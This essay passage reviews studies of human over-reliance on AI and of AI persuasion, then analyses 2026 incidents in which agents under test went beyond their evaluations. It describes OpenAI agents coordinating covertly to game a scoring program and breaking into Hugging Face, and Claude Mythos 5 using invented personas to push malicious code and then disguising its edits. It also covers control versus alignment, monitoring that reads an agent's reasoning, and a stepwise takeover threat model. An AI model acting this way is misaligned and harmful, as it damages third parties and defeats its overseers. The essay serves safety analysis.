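### Training, friction and accountability

Explaining the AI's reasoning is a popular remedy, but the results have been disappointing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations and a breakdown of the advice raised the share of correct choices from 61.8% to 66.9%, but this was because people followed the AI more often. They became no better at telling good advice from bad. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

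Practice with failures seems more useful. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Students who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to rule out mistakes. The experiment had only 24 participants and could not show whether the benefit would last for years.

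Friction makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several kinds of friction with 199 people, such as asking them to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that sells AI tools therefore has a commercial reason to remove the friction that works, unless its customers demand it or the law requires it.

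Accountability can also help, depending on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from over-relying on the aid. A reviewer who has to justify the length of the queue doesn't have the same reason to check an automated system's output. Many organisations measure speed every day but accuracy only after a scandal, so their staff may be careless even when they are held accountable.

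### How persuasive AI is

Persuasion may also change a cautious person's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading AI models are more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. British volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

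| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then trained against the AI that had beaten them and tried again. They narrowed the gap but still lost by about four points.

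The AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote faster and wrote more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was actually false, so being suspicious of false claims would do little to protect them.

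The researchers also tested whether persuasion changed what people did, using a £1 bonus that participants could keep or donate to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

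Most of this influence faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This is reassuring about elections, where a campaign needs people to hold an opinion until they vote, but less so about a decision that someone makes at the end of the conversation and cannot reverse.

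### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited American voters to use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups for another eight. For one group, the assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

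Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and by 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point shift is within the margin of error, although there was a small effect on the finer scale.

The covert assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also brief. Conversations that included a mention had a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received the arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

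Users in the covert group partly noticed. They were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it. They trusted it as much as other users did and used it about as often, but their continued use is hard to interpret because Velez and colleagues paid all participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

Covert persuasion had more effect when the topic was certain to come up. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly spoke favourably of it to half of them. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later. A minister who asks an AI adviser whether to automate air defence has also already raised the subject. The small effect of covert persuasion in everyday use is therefore better evidence about mass opinion than about advice to a few powerful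 people.

Velez and colleagues also deliberately restrained their instructions to the covert assistant. They think that a company could have more effect by raising political topics more often or arguing more forcefully, but that either change would make the effort easier to detect. A model specially trained to persuade could also have more effect, but they did not test one.

### Does a donation count as acting against one's interest?

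Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The donation experiment is the closest test so far because it involved trained people and real money, and the AI clearly won.

Donors end up with less money, but most people's interests include more than money, and someone who gives 30 pence to a children's charity may be glad they did. Much of the AI's advantage also came from larger gifts. It raised the share of people who donated by only six percentage points more than the canvassers did, while its donors gave about 13 pence more on average. Giving a small sum to a cause that many people already support doesn't count as acting against one's own interest in the sense that matters here. Handing a stranger one's savings or giving an unsafe system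 control of a weapon would be closer.

The canvassers also lacked the tools that the prediction allows for. Hackenburg and colleagues had turned off copying and pasting, so the canvassers could not use prepared replies, and each worked alone. A team with a library of prepared arguments might have narrowed the gap, since the AI lost its lead over debaters when it had to write at their speed.

The prediction therefore survives, but it looks weaker than it did in 2025. Skilled people turned out not to match AI in written argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor now have to rely on a difference between harmless and harmful persuasion that nobody has tested at high stakes. The covert experiment gives some support to their broader distinction between capability and power, because a highly persuasive model had little influence when it rarely had the chance to present its arguments.

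### What small stakes leave out

Nobody in these experiments could cause a disaster. Participants usually risked no more than a lost bonus, and the radiologists were not treating the women whose scans they read. Higher stakes could make people more careful, as accountability did in the flight task. But high-stakes decisions could also leave less time to check, as when an officer has to judge a missile alert within minutes.

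The experiments are also too small to measure very rare failures. Suppose people in an experiment review 1,000 dangerous requests and approve none. The true approval rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an organisation that received 10,000 such requests a year might approve 30 of them, and a single approval would be enough for some catastrophes.

Most participants made their choices alone, whereas a government usually requires several people to agree. Extra reviewers give real protection if each examines the evidence separately, but much less if they all read the same AI-written summary, because one persuasive error could mislead all of them. Most of these studies also lasted no more than a few months, but an officer might work with the same reliable system for ten years before it makes its first serious mistake.

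Armed forces and AI companies could test some of this on their own staff. They could plant false recommendations in realistic exercises, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms, and count how many the staff accept, including late in a shift and after months without an error. Staff who know about such tests may also check more carefully the rest of the time.

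## Cases in which few adopters, or none, were needed

In July 2026 two organisations testing how well AI models could hack found that some of the AI agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real companies and people. Both organisations had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the tests. The targets had not chosen to use these agents, so their opinion of AI did not protect them.

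### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had built for internal use and did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, played a smaller part.

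The test gives each agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of data as proof that it got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet, but they found ways round both restrictions and began leaving one another messages in shared internal software. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to study what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

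The incident seems to have started with impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never before solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work. But a published paper about the test led them to expect that the scoring program would also check how they had got each answer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the program made no such check and they could have cheated successfully days earlier.

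The models write out their reasoning, so investigators could read the reasoning before each step. Some agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task and that the access was unauthorised, but carried on. One stopped at this point but resumed when another agent posted "GO" on the board, as if that were permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals made little difference. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack.

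The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and they copied some private test data to a public page. They also took over part of another company's application on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products. The breach was serious, but people contained it, which fits the description of bounded loss of control.

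### Who noticed, and what stopped the attack

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage. Security staff rebuild the software, which wipes the board, and tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
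| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, informs Hugging Face and tells the public |

Hugging Face ended the attack, with some help from luck. A large share of the agents' runs stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. According to Mathew Ingram's *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* (2026), Hugging Face had worked out that an autonomous agent was responsible but could not tell whose it was. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the company's first containment measures to 20 July, a week after the last serious activity against Hugging Face.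 In the meantime, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of one research cluster.

OpenAI had received a warning seven weeks earlier. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what their colleagues had seen in May, so the security team fixed the fault without realising that agents had been using the software to communicate. A small first failure protects people only if somebody who can stop the next one learns about it.

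The company also had automated monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved at least some of its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. In a later experiment, the software and instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI's researchers had left out of their original test, made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. When a company adds safeguards as it prepares a model for release, the period before release can be more dangerous than the period after, and outside adopters have not yet had a chance to refuse the model.

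METR's investigation was independent, but within limits. METR spent six days on site and took no payment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine, which excluded the training runs in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it was aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

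### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem on 28 July. It had tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's August *Incident Report* identifies 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
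|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The table overstates how much is known about each model. Agents in later runs reused accounts and files left by an earlier agent, so the nine runs are not independent. 44 runs without an incident are also consistent with a true incident rate of nearly 7%.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which anyone can use and suggest changes to. It researched the project's maintainers and used accounts for several invented people to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only inside an isolated system built for that purpose. AISI found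 no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, so this was not an escape. It had given them no instruction to leave outsiders alone, because that had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs with sound instructions. The activity continued from 25 to 28 July because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran. Once general security monitoring flagged odd traffic, staff stopped everything within an hour.

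Human caution worked here, but it came from the target, who would have had to judge a stranger's code whatever anyone thought of AI. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached everyone who installed the project, including people who refuse to use AI. AISI calls the margin narrow in several of the cases because it rested on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier behind it. Such vigilance can fade. The GitHub reviewers, who were doing much the same job as this maintainer, became more willing to approve agents' changes within months.

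Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the real internet. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as serious.

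*AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) adds disclosures by Meta and Google, and a June incident in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It also describes an October case in South Korea, where an open-source AI tool for testing security exposed the data of over 65,000 people held by financial institutions. Open-source tools matter for a different reason from the laboratory tests, since a person can run one without an AI company's permission.

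### A failure of security or of alignment

Many cybersecurity specialists regard the incidents as negligence. They think OpenAI skipped basic precautions and that nothing the agents did marks a new stage in hacking. Many people in AI safety see the incidents as an alignment failure that will get worse as agents become more capable and learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a position between these two.

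They agree with the specialists that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think old security methods will be enough for future agents. Control is not a solved problem, and they think it will keep pace with more capable agents only if people invest in it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also regard the incidents as primarily a matter of security. Many in the safety community treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself, because they assume that it could do endless kinds of harm. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to identify particular dangers and build defences against each. Cyberattacks have become urgent because agents can carry them out by themselves, and Kapoor and Narayanan want similar investment against biological and military risks. They share the safety community's view that new technical measures and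 policies are urgently needed, but argue that extra investment is more likely to be effective if it goes into control rather than alignment. Because this claim is about extra investment, someone could accept it and still think alignment important.

They propose research on better methods of control, work to turn existing methods into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they see corporate governance standards as a main way to set the pace of development.

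Getting staff to use the tools is also an adoption problem. OpenAI had already built monitors that could have caught the agents but had not extended them to these tests. Slow diffusion kept a safeguard out of use here, though people in this debate usually discuss it as a barrier to dangerous systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan now also write that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as hacking, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its progress is. The admission about development risks matters most for adoption barriers, since *AI as Normal Technology* had located the risks mainly in deployment. The admission about precautions weakens the hope that the market will enforce good control, because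 buyers can abandon a company whose product makes too many errors, but internal tests don't involve buyers.

Critics who emphasise alignment think these concessions do not go far enough. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough if models keep improving. Developers would have to fix the training that produces this behaviour, and he thinks they do not know how. In *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Scott Alexander attributes the behaviour to the way companies train models, first to predict text and then to complete tasks such as coding and hacking. He thinks the later training instils goals based on success, including a general drive to gain abilities that make success more likely. He considers the attack a textbook case of an AI system pursuing such goals in ways nobody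 intended.

OpenAI's findings give this explanation some support. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then rewarded this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during the run. Better security would have contained the agents' tendency to act in these ways, but would not have removed it.

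The evidence on Mythos 5 supports the same conclusion. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), treats the incident as a failure of alignment as well as security. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying experiments, which replayed the original test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but less marked results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside AISI's findings, acknowledges that the model's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations.

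These results make it hard to excuse the behaviour as a misunderstanding about what was real. They also create a problem for control, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may find a plausible statement that everyone involved is simulated and let the action through.

Kapoor and Narayanan have the better case on the July incidents alone, because ordinary isolation and monitoring would have prevented most of the harm whatever the models' goals. Their argument is less secure for later models, which are the main point of disagreement. They think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and were incompetent at hiding their traces. But METR found that the agents were not trying to hide from people. At least 20% of the agents in its records showed clear interest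 in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small trials, but in every observed case they did it to deceive the scoring program. The traces they left are therefore little evidence of how well they could deceive investigators if they tried.

Some incidents took months to become widely known. OpenAI's security alert came 68 days after the first message on the board, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. The harm stayed small during those months, as the continuity hypothesis would predict, but more capable agents could do more harm in the same time.

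*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful human metaphor that hides important issues. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) also rejects the word, but adds that the systems still pose risks. The objection is reasonable, but an agent that pursues a test score through another company's servers can do damage without a rebellious motive. Moody himself is worried by one case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and posed as its administrator.

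### When the developer is the only adopter

A few people at OpenAI decided to run those tests and chose which safeguards to leave off. Similarly few people decide how a company uses its models internally from day to day. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and a company can use its own model this way without the agreement of any customer, regulator or procurement officer. AISI concluded from its own incident that harm may now come from capable agents working inside a laboratory or with privileged access, as well as from people who misuse public models.

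The same few people can also stop. After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI put up these real barriers within weeks, but only after the breach had occurred.

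Competition makes it harder to act earlier. Torreggiani and colleagues compare the race to adopt AI with two earlier ones. Steam-age industrialists argued that rapid innovation made safety rules obsolete, while boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. Social media companies later raced for users despite knowing of the harm to young people. Torreggiani and colleagues argue that in both cases the first movers benefited, while the harm fell on people who had little say.

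Anthropic has tried slowing down alone. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful.

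The AI Futures Project's median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) was that six weeks of the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of that time. The figure comes from a forecasting model and depends on its assumptions, but it is plausible that the postponement would be much shorter than the delay, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and other companies have not stopped theirs.

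The 14-day wait probably doesn't delay research much either, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 10% faster, the company would lose only a little over a day's work by going two weeks without it. If each new model sped up research far more than the one before, the delay would be greater, and the company would be under more pressure to drop the wait.

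Anthropic's 14-day wait may do more good as a chance to find faults before a model helps to build its successor. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised behaviour about two weeks after the first message on the board, but almost eight more weeks passed before an alert led to a full investigation. At that speed, a 14-day wait would have ended long before anyone with the power to act understood the problem. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's agents were still in training and Anthropic's wait applies to new frontier models, but it suggests that a waiting period needs people with the time and authority to use it.

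Public opinion has some influence on AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the reaction to the relatively small harms of 2026 as fierce, and credit the safety community with keeping up pressure on the companies. This pressure works differently from refusing to use a product. People who never use a chatbot can push a company to be more careful, but only after they hear about what happens inside it. They heard about the July attack because one victim disclosed it and OpenAI then identified itself.

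### The Pentagon and a supplier's refusal

The company that makes a model can itself be a barrier to its military use. Anthropic asked the US Defense Department for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider in October.

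*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's statements. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

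A supplier's refusal can stop an army from using that supplier's model for a particular purpose, but the army can look elsewhere. The Pentagon, for example, signed contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors in the summer of 2025. If each of four suppliers had an independent 70% chance of refusing some dangerous use, all four would refuse only 24% of the time. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because one company's refusal might encourage the others to refuse, or its punishment might frighten them into complying.

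The court's reasoning also makes it harder for a company to enforce its conditions. Enforcement is most reliable if the company keeps some control over the model after the sale, such as the ability to change or withdraw it, but the majority accepted that this kind of influence was a reason for distrust. Armed forces therefore have grounds to prefer models that they can run and modify themselves, which leaves the supplier with only a contract to enforce its conditions. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have capabilities comparable to those in the July incident. Anyone who downloads an open-source model can use it without asking a supplier.

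The dispute shows that a government was willing to penalise a supplier rather than accept its limits, which makes refusal a hard barrier for suppliers to maintain. It doesn't show that the Pentagon has given Claude, or any other model, control of a weapon. A ministry may reject restrictions because it wants to keep its options open or dislikes taking orders from a contractor. Officers might still distrust the system, and testing might still take years.

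The refusal may have been more useful as a warning. It turned a disagreement over contract terms into a public court case, so legislators now know that the limits on military AI depend partly on the terms one company will accept. A law against autonomous weapons would apply to every supplier.

### What a catastrophe would still have needed

The July incidents show that AI agents can take harmful, unauthorised action without wide adoption. The incidents did not come close to causing mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Nevertheless, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She found hundreds of agents running joint projects, with some risking failure at their own tasks to get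 information for the rest. She had expected a few agents that had broken out separately and gone looking for answers.

Her 50% is an impression of how much of the way has been covered, not a probability, and the rest may be harder. The route she describes goes through the AI company itself and has several more steps.

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 | Whose decisions could stop it |
|---|---|---|
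| Agents cooperate against their developer's instructions | It happened in July | The developer's |
| They keep running in secret | Activity went uninvestigated for weeks, but people found it and stopped it | The developer's |
| They disable the systems meant to detect them | They gained control of one research cluster and altered small parts of their own records | The developer's |
| They draw in newer and more capable models | No known case | The developer's |
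| They control the company's operations and its AI research | AI does much of the work, but people set directions and approve releases | The developer's |
| Governments and armed forces depend on these systems, which the agents then use to seize power | Contracts and everyday use, but no known case of full dependence | Governments' and armed forces' |

Cotra wrote in late August that frontier agents would probably be able to maintain a secret foothold inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. That forecast is about whether agents could take the second step, not whether they would. She also thinks the July agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scoring program. METR's finding that the agents altered their own records makes this plausible, but nobody has seen a group of agents stay hidden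 from people who were looking for them.

A cyberattack alone might cause a catastrophe, without a takeover. Agents would need a target whose failure could kill enormous numbers of people, such as a continent's power and water systems. They would have to persist after the defenders responded, and the damage would have to spread faster than engineers could repair it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face lost their access within about two days, and the company could replace stolen credentials and rebuild its servers. The attempt on the open-source project was smaller but could have spread further, because other people's computers would have installed the malicious code as part of ordinary software.

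Both incidents happened in tests where safeguards were off and some of the agents could not solve their tasks by permitted means, so their rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. They are better evidence about testing itself, which developers repeat with every new and more capable model.

Public distrust would not directly block any of the first five steps in Cotra's route, because all of them take place inside one company. At the last step, however, a government that had refused to depend on the company's systems, or had kept the staff and equipment to work without them, could still resist.
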